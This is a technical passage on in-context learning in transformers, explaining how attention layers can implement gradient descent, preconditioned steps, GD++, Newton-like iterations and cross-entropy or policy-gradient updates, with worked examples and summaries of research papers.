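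A vector can resemble a review without the model using that information. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) therefore tested Gemma-2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters, by cutting connections between positions in the prompt. They cut a connection by replacing the keys and values that pass along it with ones from a prompt of random words. They first kept only the connections from each demonstration's input to its output, and from the outputs and the new question to the final arrow. The model retained at least 85 percent of its accuracy on three of five tasks, but less than 60 percent on the other two, capitalising words and naming capital cities.

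Adding connections between the inputs of different demonstrations, or between their outputs, brought accuracy back to at least 90 percent of the full model's. So for some tasks the pair from a later demonstration also depends on earlier ones. Bakalova and colleagues also found that the final arrow doesn't depend on the particular examples. The model still answered correctly when they replaced the keys and values this arrow reads from the output tokens with ones from other demonstrations of the same task. The implied pair from "Paris" may therefore carry the relation between countries and capitals rather than the fact about France.

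The closest match to the dual model's training pairs comes from *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026). Gao and Gao prompted three models of three to four billion parameters with sentences that had made-up labels such as "foo" and "bar", which pretraining can't have linked to the sentences. They replaced a demonstration's sentence with one from the other class and kept its label. They then inserted only the changed keys at the label tokens, in layers 21 to 29, into a run of the original prompt. This reproduced about 82 percent of the effect on the answer. When they exchanged the labels instead, the values in the same layers of Qwen3-4B accounted for 86 percent of the effect. So in these layers, a label token's key holds information from the sentence and its value holds the label.

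However, the key seems to hold very little of the sentence, since replacing a sentence with another from the same class barely changed the answer. Before these heads act, about twenty earlier heads have written each sentence's class into its label token. So the dual model starts from inputs like "unpleasant" and only has to connect them with "foo" or "bar".

Some of the attention also goes to a token that supplies no useful example. In Qwen3-4B, the most selective of these heads put 34 to 36 percent of their attention on the first position of the prompt, and one of them put 91 percent there when no label occurred twice. Gao and Gao think unneeded attention goes to this position. The identity turns the token there into a training pair with a large weight, although the pair gives the dual model no information about the labels.

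### Sequences without marked labels

Ordinary text has no demonstrations, but we can still treat each token as an input and the next token as its label. Sander, Giryes and colleagues (2024), in *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?*, study this case with sequences in which a matrix W turns each vector into the next, so that s_{t+1} = W s_t. Every sequence has a different W, which the transformer has to infer. The loss of the dual model, which they call the inner objective, is a squared error:

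```
L(W) = ½ Σ_t ‖s_{t+1} − W s_t‖²,    t = 1, ..., T − 1
```

A sequence of T tokens gives T − 1 pairs, and every token except the first and last serves both as a label and as an input. Suppose W rotates vectors by 90 degrees and the sequence so far is (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0). The two pairs are (1, 0) → (0, 1) and (0, 1) → (−1, 0). One step from zero with learning rate 1 gives

```
W = | 0  −1 |
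    | 1   0 |
```

which is exactly the rotation, so the model correctly predicts (0, −1) as the next vector.

Sander and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that one gradient step from zero on this loss is the best their single linear attention layer can do. They assume that the matrices W preserve lengths and commute with one another, as rotations in a plane do, and that the sequences contain no noise. They also require the nonzero blocks of the attention matrices to be multiples of the identity, and each token to already contain its predecessor, in the form (0, s_t, s_{t−1}).

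The last assumption also requires copying, but each token only has to copy from earlier tokens, which a causal mask allows. Sander and colleagues show that a softmax layer with two heads can produce these tokens to any precision. They still consider the reliance on earlier layers a substantial drawback. They object similarly to the joined tokens in the regression studies, since nothing guarantees that a transformer's first layer will produce them.

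A few-shot prompt is also a sequence, but many of its successive pairs have nothing to do with the task. If we read the running example as 1, 2, 2, 4, 3, the pairs are 1 → 2, 2 → 2, 2 → 4 and 4 → 3. The second and fourth pairs lead from an answer to the next question. Including them lowers the best-fitting slope from 2 to 1.04 and the prediction for 3 from 6 to 3.12. A model that learns the task from such a prompt has to give these pairs little weight.

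In the sentiment prompt, the useful pair of consecutive tokens is the first arrow followed by "bad", and it is useful only if the arrow's vector already encodes the review. That would fit what the study of Llama 3 and Falcon found at the token before the label. In Gemma-2, however, Bakalova and colleagues found that the separators were mostly unnecessary because the label tokens got the input directly.

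### Causal attention and online learning

Causal attention, the kind GPT models use, doesn't change the gradient step of a single layer, because the query comes last and can attend to all the demonstrations. It does affect the second layer, because the first layer has also updated each demonstration, using only itself and the ones before it. In the running example, the first demonstration is left with a residual of 1.7 under causal attention, compared with 0.5 when it can also attend to the second demonstration.

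Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM Is Not Optimal for In-Context Learning*, compare causal attention with prefix attention, in which all the demonstrations can attend to one another. They use von Oswald and colleagues' matrices and joined tokens in both cases. With prefix attention and a suitable learning rate, the predictions approach the least-squares solution as the number of layers grows. With causal attention, each position j has its own weights w_j, and in the limit of many layers these satisfy

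```
w_{j+1} = w_j + (y_{j+1} − w_j · x_{j+1}) x_{j+1} / ‖x_{j+1}‖²
```

This is online gradient descent, which processes one example at a time. Each step fits the newest demonstration exactly and can worsen the fit to earlier ones.

Suppose the true weights are (1, 1), and the demonstrations have inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) with labels 1 and 2. In this order, the first step gives the weights (1, 0) and the second gives (1.5, 0.5), so the prediction for the input (0, 1) is 0.5. In the reverse order, the first step gives the true weights, so the prediction is 1, which is correct. With prefix attention, the prediction is 1 in both orders.

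The standard guarantee for online gradient descent requires steps that shrink over time, and these steps don't shrink. Ding and colleagues conclude that causal attention may not reach the best solution, however many demonstrations the prompt contains. In their noise-free simulations, it eventually reached that solution when the inputs averaged zero, but it needed more than 100 demonstrations to bring the squared error below 0.01. Noisy labels should be a greater problem, since the final weights always fit the last label exactly, including its noise.

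The theorem applies only to the hand-chosen matrices, and a trained causal transformer might find better ones. Ding and colleagues therefore trained 24-layer softmax transformers on synthetic tasks with 40 demonstrations. They also pretrained decoder-only versions of the T5 language model with each kind of attention, finetuned them on instructions, and tested them on two benchmarks. MMLU consists of exam questions from 57 subjects, and BBH has 23 difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the results for transformers with different weights in each layer and for the largest T5 model:

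| Test | Prefix attention | Causal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, squared error | 0.0025 | 0.016 |
| Nonlinear regression, squared error | 0.00009 | 0.0029 |
| Three-class classification, error rate | 27.6% | 32.1% |
| MMLU with 5 demonstrations, accuracy | 39.5% | 30.5% |
| BBH with 3 demonstrations, accuracy | 35.8% | 32.0% |

Prefix attention was also more accurate at the two smaller T5 sizes, though the smallest model gained only 0.8 points on MMLU. The regression results fit the theory well. The T5 results are weaker evidence about online learning, because prefix attention also lets each word in a question attend to the words after it as well as those before it, which could improve accuracy on its own.

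### Deciding what counts as a training example

For a given prompt and attention head, the following checks separate labelled examples from other implied pairs:

1. List the tokens that contribute noticeably to the head's output, including separators and the first token. A token contributes little if its attention weight or its value vector is close to zero.
2. Set aside the tokens of the new question if the starting weights are supposed to represent the model without demonstrations.
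3. For each remaining token, check whether its vector could hold both an input and that input's label. In the first layer this requires joined tokens. With causal attention in later layers, it has to be the last token of the label or a token after it.
4. Replace a demonstration's input with one that should have a different label, but keep the old label in the prompt. Insert only the changed key at the token into the original run. If the prediction moves, the implied input carries information about the real input.
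5. Change the label instead and insert only the changed value. If the prediction moves accordingly, the implied label carries information about the real label. A token that passes this test and the one for its key supplies a labelled example.
6. Change an earlier demonstration and compute the key and value again. If they change, the pair belongs to this particular prompt, and we can't reuse it as an independent example in another one.

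## Which objective models trained on regression settle on

Some attention weights implement a gradient step on the squared error, but training might find other weights that predict as well or better. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks and compared it with a gradient step.

Each prompt contained ten demonstrations with ten-dimensional inputs. The researchers drew every input component uniformly between −1 and 1, drew new true weights from a normal distribution for each prompt, and computed the labels without noise. The tokens used the same joined format as the hand-built layer. Every training update used 2,048 new prompts, so the layer never trained on the same task twice and couldn't store the answers in its weights.

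### A trained layer compared with a gradient step

The comparison model was the hand-built layer with starting weights of zero. Its only free parameter was the learning rate, which von Oswald and colleagues tuned on 10,000 tasks. On 10,000 validation tasks, the two layers made almost the same predictions and had almost the same average loss.

They also compared sensitivities, the derivatives of the prediction with respect to the test input. A linear attention layer's prediction is linear in the test input, so its sensitivity is the dual model's weight vector after the step. The two vectors pointed in almost exactly the same direction and differed little in length.

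The trained attention weights also visibly matched the hand-built ones after correction for the arbitrary scale of the matrix products. A layer with weights halfway between the two had the same loss.

The trained layer and the gradient step still agreed on prompts unlike those in training. As the range of the inputs widened, both got worse together. An exact least-squares fit wouldn't get worse in this way. If we double all the inputs and keep the true weights, the labels double too, so a gradient step from zero gives weights four times as large, while least squares still finds the true weights.

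None of these tests can distinguish the squared error from the inner-product loss, because both give the same gradient step from zero weights. But von Oswald and colleagues also applied the trained layer repeatedly, although they had trained it for a single use. Both the trained layer and the hand-built one diverged, because the learning rate suited only one step. When they multiplied each update by 0.75, the loss fell steadily and at the same rate for both layers over 50 repetitions. Repeated steps on the inner-product loss would have added the same update every time and soon overshot, so the falling loss is good evidence for squared error.

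### Theorems about the best single layer

Three papers from 2023 explain why training produces this result. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, by Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, and *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* work out which weights minimise the training loss. The loss isn't convex, so training could get stuck elsewhere, but *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* proves that it can reach such a minimum. The proof is for gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on the average loss over all possible prompts, from a suitable random start.

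All three papers assume one linear attention layer without an MLP, tokens that each hold an input and its label, and normally distributed inputs. Their other assumptions differ. In the table, I is the identity matrix and Λ is any invertible covariance matrix.

| Source | Input covariance | What generates the labels | Label noise | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues | Λ | linear weights with covariance I | no | one step with a preconditioner that depends on Λ and on the number of demonstrations |
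| *One Step of Gradient Descent* | I | linear weights with covariance I | yes | one plain step |
| *One Step of Gradient Descent* | Λ | linear weights with covariance Λ⁻¹ | yes | one step with preconditioner Λ⁻¹ |
| *One Step of Gradient Descent* | I | random nonlinear functions | yes | one plain step for a linear model |

The theorems don't describe how smoothly ordinary training reaches that solution. In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, training runs with some random seeds made almost no progress for a long time before the loss suddenly dropped. Adding a second attention head removed these delays.

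### Why the best step size is below one

The simplest case has N demonstrations without noise, and the d input components and the true weights w all come from a standard normal distribution. We can work out the best step size directly. Let

```
M = Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ
```

Since each label is w · x_i, a step of size a from zero, with the loss averaged over the demonstrations, gives the weights (a/N)Mw. The test input is also standard normal, so the expected squared error of the prediction is the squared distance between these weights and w. Averaging over w as well gives

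```
E(a) = E ‖(a/N) M w − w‖²
     = d − (2a/N) E trace(M) + (a²/N²) E trace(M²)
```

The trace of M is the sum of the squared lengths of the inputs, which is Nd on average. The trace of M² is the sum of (x_i · x_j)² over all pairs i and j. The N pairs with i = j contribute d(d + 2) each on average, and the N(N − 1) other pairs contribute d each:

```
E trace(M²) = N d (d + 2) + N (N − 1) d = N d (N + d + 1)
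E(a)        = d [ 1 − 2a + a² (N + d + 1)/N ]
```

This is smallest at

```
a = N / (N + d + 1)
```

where the error is d(d + 1)/(N + d + 1). This is the step size in Ahn and colleagues' theorem when the covariance is the identity. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis, gives a similar derivation with an arbitrary matrix in place of the number a, and finds that this multiple of the identity is the only minimum.

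With a step size of one, the fitted weights would be right on average, because the average of M/N is the identity. But in any one prompt, the random inputs overlap, which adds errors that grow with the square of the step size. A smaller step makes the fitted weights too short on average but much less noisy. With ten demonstrations in ten dimensions, the best step size is 10/21, or about 0.48, and the expected error is 5.2. Ignoring the demonstrations and always predicting zero would give an error of 10, and a full step would give 11.

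By the same calculation, label noise with variance σ² makes the best step even smaller, N/(N + d + 1 + σ²).

Training fixes this step size in the layer's weights, so it suits only prompts about as long as those used in training. Ahn and colleagues' layer divides the sum over demonstrations by the number of demonstrations. If we trained it on prompts with ten demonstrations and then gave it one with a thousand, M/N would be close to the identity, and the layer would return only about 0.48 times the right answer.

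### Preconditioning for uneven inputs

If some input directions vary more than others, a plain step from zero exaggerates those directions, however many demonstrations there are. Ahn and colleagues prove that the best layer corrects for this with a preconditioner. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance λ, it multiplies the gradient by

```
1 / [ λ (N + 1)/N + (1/N) × (sum of the variances in all directions) ]
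```

With many demonstrations, this is close to 1/λ, which would undo the exaggeration exactly. Suppose two directions have variances 4 and 1. With a thousand demonstrations, the factors are about 0.249 and 0.994, almost 1/4 and 1. With ten demonstrations, they are 0.204 and 0.625, so on average the layer recovers 82 percent of the true weight in the first direction and 63 percent in the second. The second term in the denominator serves the same purpose as the small step size in the previous calculation and has more effect in the direction where the inputs vary less.

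The preconditioner also depends on how the true weights vary. If their covariance is Λ⁻¹, each direction contributes equally to the labels on average. Rescaling the inputs turns the problem into the case with identity covariance, and the best preconditioner is exactly Λ⁻¹ times a single step size.

In both cases the dual model's loss is still compatible with squared error. The preconditioner is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so it has a square root F. We can then describe the layer as taking a plain gradient step with inputs Fx_i and the original labels. A trained regression layer therefore has the shared feature space that O'Desky found missing from the attention heads of language models.

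But F is fixed after training, and the inputs may change. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* finds that the trained layer is robust to several kinds of change between training and testing, but not to a change in the distribution of the inputs. Training on prompts with many different input covariances didn't solve this, because a single linear layer still has only one matrix for all of them. Larger nonlinear transformers did better in the paper's experiments, especially after training on varied covariances, so they must be doing something other than one step with a fixed preconditioner.

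### Nonlinear targets and the implied loss

The result about nonlinear targets in *One Step of Gradient Descent* is the most relevant to the implied loss. The theorem assumes standard normal inputs and labels generated by a random function f, with added noise. The distribution of f must not change when we rotate the inputs or flip the sign of f. Neural networks of any depth meet this condition if their first and last layers have normally distributed random weights. The best single layer still takes one gradient step from zero for a linear model, with a learning rate that may depend on the family of functions.

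The two symmetries roughly explain why. The layer's output has to be linear in the test input. Because no direction is special, treating input directions differently can't help the layer. The sign symmetry removes any benefit from terms with even powers of the labels, such as their squares, because these terms wouldn't change sign when f does.

So the linear dual model reflects what the layer can compute, and it needn't match the rule behind the labels. If a trained layer takes a linear gradient step, we can't conclude that its tasks were linear, or even that the step improves its predictions. For example, f could be ‖x‖² or −‖x‖² with equal probability. This family satisfies the theorem's conditions, but no linear function of the test input predicts the labels better than always predicting zero. The best learning rate is therefore zero, and the layer ignores its demonstrations.

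Adding an MLP before the attention layer allows a more suitable dual model. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such a transformer on sine waves with random amplitudes and phases, using ten points from each wave. They also trained a model with the same kind of MLP but with its attention layer fixed to perform a gradient step. The two models made similar predictions before and after the attention layer, which is consistent with the trained attention layer taking a gradient step on squared error, using the MLP's features. Both MLPs started from the same random weights, which may have made the match closer. The MLP also processes the labels in the demonstration tokens, so the dual model may train on labels that differ from the original ones.

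### Deeper models also transform the inputs

Transformers with several linear attention layers did better in von Oswald and colleagues' experiments than the same number of plain gradient steps. Their behaviour closely matched GD++, in which each layer updates the labels as before and also changes the inputs:

```
x_j  →  (I − γM) x_j
```

Here γ is a small positive number. The change needs no extra attention head, because the value matrix can carry the input part of each token along with the label part.

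Each eigenvalue λ of M measures how much the demonstrations vary along one direction. After the transformation it becomes λ(1 − γλ)². With γ = 0.1, eigenvalues of 1 and 4 become 0.81 and 1.44, so the ratio between them falls from 4 to about 1.8. Gradient descent needs a learning rate small enough for the direction with the largest eigenvalue, which makes it slow in the direction with the smallest. A lower ratio therefore speeds up gradient descent.

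The trained values of γ fit this explanation. With 25 demonstrations, a trained two-layer model had γ = 0.099, while the eigenvalues of M ranged from 0.097 to 7.7 across 10,000 tasks. An eigenvalue of 1/γ, here about 10, would become zero, leaving the next layer no information about that direction. The trained γ was large enough to shrink the large eigenvalues considerably without reducing any of them to zero.

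A two-layer model that used the same weights in both layers matched GD++ with one learning rate and one γ. A five-layer model with different weights in each layer needed a separate learning rate and γ for each layer, ten numbers in all. For the two-layer model, weights halfway between the trained ones and the GD++ ones worked equally well. For the five-layer model, the halfway weights raised the loss, so the evidence that it matches GD++ comes from its predictions and sensitivities, not its weights. The match got worse when the inputs were far outside the training range.

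The input transformation might seem to give each layer a different objective. But if we write H for I − γM and r_i for the errors left by the first layer, the second layer adds

```
(η/N) Σ_i r_i (H x_i) · (H x_test)  =  (η/N) Σ_i r_i x_iᵀ H² x_test
```

to the prediction. This is a gradient step on the original squared error with H² as a preconditioner. The loss and the labels are the same as in plain gradient descent, but the layer computes the preconditioner from the prompt, unlike the fixed preconditioner of a single layer.

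Ahn and colleagues provide theory for deeper models, though it is weaker than for one layer. They assume that the true regression weights have covariance Λ⁻¹. They prove that if the layers can't change the inputs, the gradient of the training loss gets arbitrarily close to zero among transformer weights whose preconditioners are all multiples of Λ⁻¹. If the layers can change the inputs, the corresponding transformer weights also apply the GD++ transformation. But a gradient near zero doesn't guarantee a minimum, and they prove that the loss can have several critical points.

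They therefore trained three-layer models on five-dimensional inputs with very uneven variances. The loss approached zero, and the preconditioners approached multiples of Λ⁻¹. When the layers could change the inputs, the step sizes grew from layer to layer, which makes sense because the inputs reaching the later layers were better conditioned.

Reusing the same weights in every layer can produce an optimiser that doesn't step straight along the negative gradient. Ott studied two such layers with two-dimensional inputs, and didn't allow them to change the inputs. The best preconditioner is a multiple of the identity with fewer than 15 demonstrations, but with 15 or more it also contains a rotation, which turns the step away from the negative gradient.

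A rotation can help because it can let the second step cancel the error that remains after the first. Suppose M/N has eigenvalues 0.5 and 1.5. A plain step of size one multiplies the error by 0.5 in the first direction and by −0.5 in the second, and an identical second step leaves a quarter of the original error in both. If we add a rotation of the right strength to each step, the remaining errors in the two directions mix and cancel exactly after the second step. Two plain steps of sizes 2 and 2/3 would also remove all the error, but identical layers can't have different step sizes.

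### One objective and several optimisers

Gradient descent, GD++ and Newton's method are optimisers that can all minimise the same squared error. Evidence that a transformer doesn't use plain gradient descent therefore doesn't necessarily count against squared error as its implied loss.

Akyürek and colleagues' larger transformers, which matched least squares on noiseless problems, are a case in point. *One Step of Gradient Descent* also credits them with the finding that, given enough capacity, transformers trained on regression can learn ridge regression. This method adds a penalty on large weights to the squared error:

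```
L_ridge(w) = ½ Σ_i (w · x_i − y_i)² + ½ σ² ‖w‖²
```

If the true weights are standard normal and the label noise has variance σ², minimizing this loss gives the best possible predictions. In the earlier example with inputs 1 and 2 and labels 2 and 4, least squares gives a slope of 2, and ridge regression with σ² = 1 gives 10/6, or about 1.67.

Training pushes even a single linear layer toward the ridge solution. *One Step of Gradient Descent* proves that the training loss equals a constant plus the expected squared distance between the layer's fitted weights and the ridge weights. The layer can't match the ridge weights exactly because it can't compute the inverse of M + σ²I that they require. On average, it gets closest by taking one step of gradient descent starting from zero. The layer's fitted weights therefore depend on both the noise in the training data and the limits of the architecture.

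A single gradient step from w = 0 can't show whether the loss includes the penalty ½σ²‖w‖², because the penalty's gradient is zero there. Stopping early can also give the same result as a penalty. In the example, one gradient step with learning rate 0.3 gave a slope of 1.5, which is also the exact ridge solution with σ² = 5/3. With the same settings, the two methods give different slopes on other prompts. For inputs 1 and 3 with labels 2 and 6, the gradient step gives 3 and ridge regression gives about 1.71.

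Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that trained transformers resemble Newton's method more than gradient descent. Newton's method for least squares needs the inverse of M, and the iterative version approximates it by repeating

```
A_{k+1} = 2A_k − A_k M A_k
w_k     = A_k Σ_i y_i x_i
```

In the two-demonstration example, M is 5 and the sum of y_i x_i is 10. If we start from A_0 = 0.15, both methods begin with the slope 1.5:

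| Further steps | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.875 | 1.875 |
| 2 | 1.969 | 1.992 |
| 3 | 1.992 | 1.99997 |

Every Newton value in the table also occurs in gradient descent, at a later step. Each Newton iteration squares the remaining relative error, while each gradient descent step multiplies it by a fixed factor. If A_0 is a multiple of the identity, then in any number of dimensions k Newton iterations give exactly the weights that gradient descent from zero reaches after 2ᵏ steps. So we can't tell the two apart from a single layer's prediction, and have to look at how quickly the predictions improve from layer to layer.

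Fu and colleagues compared transformer layers with steps of iterative Newton and gradient descent. Successive layers matched evenly spaced Newton iterations, with about three iterations per middle layer, while gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match them. The transformers also learned from data with very uneven input variances, on which iterative Newton works well but gradient descent does poorly. These results are strong evidence against plain gradient descent with one step per layer, but iterative Newton and gradient descent both approach the same least-squares solution.

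The evidence that the layers run Newton's method is weaker. Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer can perform k iterations with k plus a constant number of layers. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) constructs one iteration for matrix inversion from two linear attention layers. Neither construction explains how one layer could perform three iterations. GD++ also improves much faster than plain gradient descent. Its first three input transformations contain powers of M up to 1, 4 and 13, because each one uses inputs that the earlier ones have changed. Fast improvement from layer to layer may therefore come from GD++ or some other fast method.

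### Which measurements separate the possibilities

| Measurement | Can separate | Can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Output of one layer that starts from zero | one gradient step from an exact least-squares fit | squared error, ridge and inner-product losses |
| Output after repeating the layer | squared error from the inner-product loss | squared error from ridge with a weak penalty |
| Predictions when the labels are noisy | ridge from a full least-squares fit | ridge from gradient descent that stops early, unless we vary the prompts |
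| Error after each layer, on inputs with uneven variances | plain gradient descent from faster optimisers | different objectives with nearly the same minimum |
| Predictions for inputs on an unfamiliar scale | fixed step sizes from an exact fit | plain gradient descent from GD++ with fixed constants |

Inspecting a model's weights can answer more of these questions than measuring its outputs, but so far it has worked best on models with one layer or identical layers.

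### Softmax, ReLU and a limited number of tasks

Softmax attention fits the one-step account less well. Von Oswald and colleagues found that one softmax head couldn't match the loss of a gradient step on linear regression. They explain this using the approximation exp(k · q) ≈ 1 + k · q for small scores. The term k · q gives the gradient step, but the 1 adds the average of the value vectors to the prediction, whatever the query is.

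A second head can subtract this average. Training a layer with two softmax heads instead of one lowered the loss considerably, and the unwanted parts of the two heads' query-key matrices almost cancelled, leaving a sum close to the diagonal matrix of the hand-built layer. Even so, it was hard to reach the loss of a real gradient step with two heads. Layer normalisation also made the match with gradient descent worse.

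For ReLU attention, Ahn and colleagues prove a result similar to the one for linear attention. When the inputs and true weights are standard normal and the query-key matrix is restricted, a best single layer has the same weights as in the linear case except for the step size, which becomes 2N/(N + 2d + 3). The step size approaches 2 for long prompts because the ReLU discards the demonstrations with negative scores, which are about half of them. But it discards different demonstrations for different test inputs, so the layer's output is no longer linear in the test input. The layer therefore doesn't compute a gradient step on a linear model, even though its weights look like those of one.

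All these results also assume a practically unlimited supply of training tasks. Von Oswald and colleagues repeated the single-layer experiment with fixed sets of 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tasks, which they reused throughout training. With very few tasks, the trained layer didn't match a gradient step. The match became almost perfect with more than 2,048 tasks, even though the tasks had only ten input dimensions.

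## Classification and reward tasks

Most few-shot prompts have words or categories as answers, so cross-entropy is a more natural candidate for the implied loss than squared error. After one gradient step from zero, the two losses can give the same class probabilities. From the second step on, they differ, and only cross-entropy requires the network to keep track of those probabilities.

### Why a second cross-entropy step is harder

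For a demonstration with training input u_i and one-hot label y_i, the error signals are

```
squared error:  e_i = η (y_i − W u_i)
cross-entropy:  e_i = η (y_i − softmax(W u_i))
```

Von Oswald and colleagues' layers take repeated gradient descent steps on squared error by subtracting each change in the prediction from the label. With cross-entropy, the error depends on the softmax of the logits, so subtracting the change in the logits from the label gives the wrong error.

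Suppose there are three classes and one demonstration of class A, with an input of length one and a learning rate of 3. Every class starts with probability 1/3, so the error signal is (2, −1, −1), and these are also the logits after the first step. Class A then has a probability of about 0.91, and the correct second error signal is only (0.27, −0.14, −0.14). If we instead subtract the logits from the label, the new "label" is (−1, 1, 1) and the second error signal is (−4, 2, 2), which lowers the probability of class A to about 0.02.

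So before each new step, the network must compute the current probabilities at every demonstration token. Linear attention can't compute a softmax exactly, but an MLP acts on each token separately, so it could approximate the probabilities from logits stored in the token. Two published constructions use nonlinear attention instead.

### Convex losses with ReLU attention

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, replace softmax attention with ReLU attention divided by the number of tokens. Each token holds its own input and label and also a copy of the dual model's current weights w. The query vector contains w, the key contains x_j and y_j, and one attention head can compute

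```
ReLU(a (w · x_j) + b y_j + c)
```

for any fixed numbers a, b and c. The head then adds a multiple of x_j to the stored weights, in proportion to this result. A gradient step needs the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction, so we need enough heads for their sum to approximate that derivative. For squared error, two heads are exact, because w · x_j − y_j equals ReLU(w · x_j − y_j) − ReLU(y_j − w · x_j). For logistic regression, which uses cross-entropy with two classes, the derivative is a smooth curve that the heads approximate with straight pieces. The upper bound on the number of heads grows roughly with the inverse square of the permitted error.

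Bai and colleagues prove that L + 1 such layers can approximate L gradient steps on a broad class of convex losses, with an error that grows only linearly with the number of steps. The proof constructs the transformer's weights but doesn't show that training finds them. It also requires the loss to have a minimum where the linear model's weights have limited length. Cross-entropy has no minimum if a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, because scaling up the separating weights always makes the correct labels more probable. Prompts with few demonstrations and many input dimensions are often separable, so the theorem often doesn't cover them.

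The construction also replaces the test input in the query vector with the weights of the model we want to train, until the last layer. If we applied the earlier matching rule to a layer before the last, we'd get a dual model whose test input is another model's weight vector.

The same network can also use different losses for different prompts. In another construction by Bai and colleagues, the transformer checks summary statistics of the prompt and performs linear regression if the labels are numbers, or logistic regression if they are classes. They also trained a single transformer on regression prompts with two levels of label noise, 0.1 and 0.5. Its predictions approached those of the best ridge regression for each level, and beat ridge regression with any single penalty for both levels. Because this experiment measured predictions, it shows that the model adapts to the noise but not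 how its layers do so.

### Class probabilities from cross-attention

Wang, Convertino and colleagues (2024), in *On Understanding Attention-Based In-Context Learning for Categorical Data*, extend the functional gradient descent of Cheng and colleagues from regression to cross-entropy. Each class c has a learned vector w_c, and the probability of class c for input x is proportional to exp(w_c · f(x)). A gradient step on the prediction function f is then

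```
f_new(x) = f(x) + (α/N) Σ_i [ w_(y_i) − Σ_c p_c(x_i) w_c ] K(x_i, x)
```

where K is a kernel, α is the learning rate and p_c(x_i) is the current probability of class c for demonstration i. The bracket is the vector of the correct class minus the average of all class vectors, weighted by their probabilities. If the class vectors are one-hot, it becomes the familiar y_i − p_i.

That weighted average is the output of softmax attention, with f(x_i) as the query and the class vectors as both keys and values. Wang and colleagues therefore follow each self-attention layer with a cross-attention layer, in which the prompt's tokens attend to the list of class vectors instead of to one another. One self-attention head updates f, a second erases the old average from each token, and the cross-attention layer writes in the new one. With a true kernel, the blocks perform exact gradient steps on the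 cross-entropy of the task's own labels. In the first step, f is zero and all classes are equally likely, so a single-step model needs no cross-attention.

GPT models have no cross-attention layer that reads the list of token vectors, so they'd have to compute the probabilities some other way. Wang and colleagues point out that the original transformer alternated self-attention with cross-attention, but its cross-attention read the encoded input text.

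They also prove that the weights that perform gradient descent are a stationary point of the training loss if the inputs have a rotationally symmetric distribution, self-attention compares only the inputs, and the cross-attention layer computes the average exactly. They suggest that a trained model will therefore implement gradient descent, but the stationary point needn't be a minimum, as in Ahn and colleagues' theorem for deeper regression models.

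Their experiments are better evidence. They trained models on prompts with ten demonstrations and 25 possible classes, and compared them with models whose weights had to follow the gradient-descent form. With enough training prompts, the two kinds of model had nearly the same accuracy and loss, both with one self-attention layer and with two full blocks. The unrestricted two-block model needed more than 25,000 training prompts, while the restricted one needed fewer than 5,000. In a separate example with fewer dimensions, the trained weights also matched the predicted ones.

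Only the two-block result is relevant to the loss, because a single step from zero can't identify cross-entropy. But that result shows agreement in average accuracy and loss, which is weaker evidence than agreement on individual predictions, and the trained model already contained the cross-attention layers. Dragutinović and colleagues compared individual predictions on 512 prompts and report that trained one-layer classifiers with linear and softmax attention match their respective gradient steps, but these are all single steps from zero.

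Wang and colleagues also tested the restricted model on photographs. Each prompt had ten images from each of five classes that were absent from training. With one block, the model was slightly less accurate than a linear classifier trained for 500 epochs on the same 50 images, and with two or three blocks it matched the classifier almost exactly. These results measure how well the construction works, not what an unrestricted transformer learns.

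For story generation, the restricted model took a single gradient step, in which the training inputs were positions in the text and the labels were the words at those positions. GPT-4o rated its stories somewhat worse than those of a one-layer transformer, but adding a feed-forward network nearly closed the gap. The restricted model had about 8,000 attention parameters, compared with 6 million in the transformer. The saving is proportionally smaller for the whole model, because the word vectors have about 26 million parameters in both. The experiment can't test repeated cross-entropy steps, since the model takes only one.

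### Responses with scores

In some tasks, the prompt lists earlier responses to one request, each with a score, but gives no correct answers, and the model must write a response that would score higher. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, compare this with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method for increasing a model's expected score. REINFORCE samples responses and changes the model so that the log-probability of each response rises in proportion to its score.

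In their construction, each token contains a response's embedding y_i (a vector that represents the response) and its score r_i. The attention matrices are

```
W_K = W_Q = | 0  0 |      W_V = | I  0 |      P = (η/N) I
            | 0  1 |            | 0  0 |
```

The key keeps only the score and the value keeps only the response. If the query token has a 1 in its score place, linear attention changes its hidden state h (the vector from which the model computes its output) to

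```
h + (η/N) Σ_i r_i y_i
```

To compare this with REINFORCE, we need the gradient of log P(y_i | h) with respect to h. In Kaneko and Baldwin's simplified output layer, this is y_i − ȳ, where ȳ is the average embedding of the responses under the current probabilities. The attention formula has no ȳ, but if we first subtract the mean from the scores, they sum to zero and ȳ cancels in the REINFORCE gradient. The match is then exact if the output matrix is also the identity. Otherwise, they claim only a structural analogy.

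In the exact case, the objective for a fixed set of responses also simplifies. Writing r̃_i for the centred scores, we get

```
(1/N) Σ_i r̃_i log P(y_i | h)  =  (1/N) h · Σ_i r̃_i y_i
```

because the softmax denominator cancels in the same way as ȳ. So the objective is linear in h and has no maximum. Its negative is an inner-product loss, with the hidden state in place of the dual model's weights. The matching rule for linear attention gives yet another description of the same layer, in which a small model learns to map scores to responses and then receives a score of 1 as its test input.

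Centring the scores also changes how they move the hidden state. If two responses score 61 and 78, the raw scores pull the hidden state towards both, while the centred scores, −8.5 and 8.5, push it away from the worse one. Softmax attention can't push the hidden state away from any response in this construction, because its weights are always positive. The prompts in the experiments contained raw scores.

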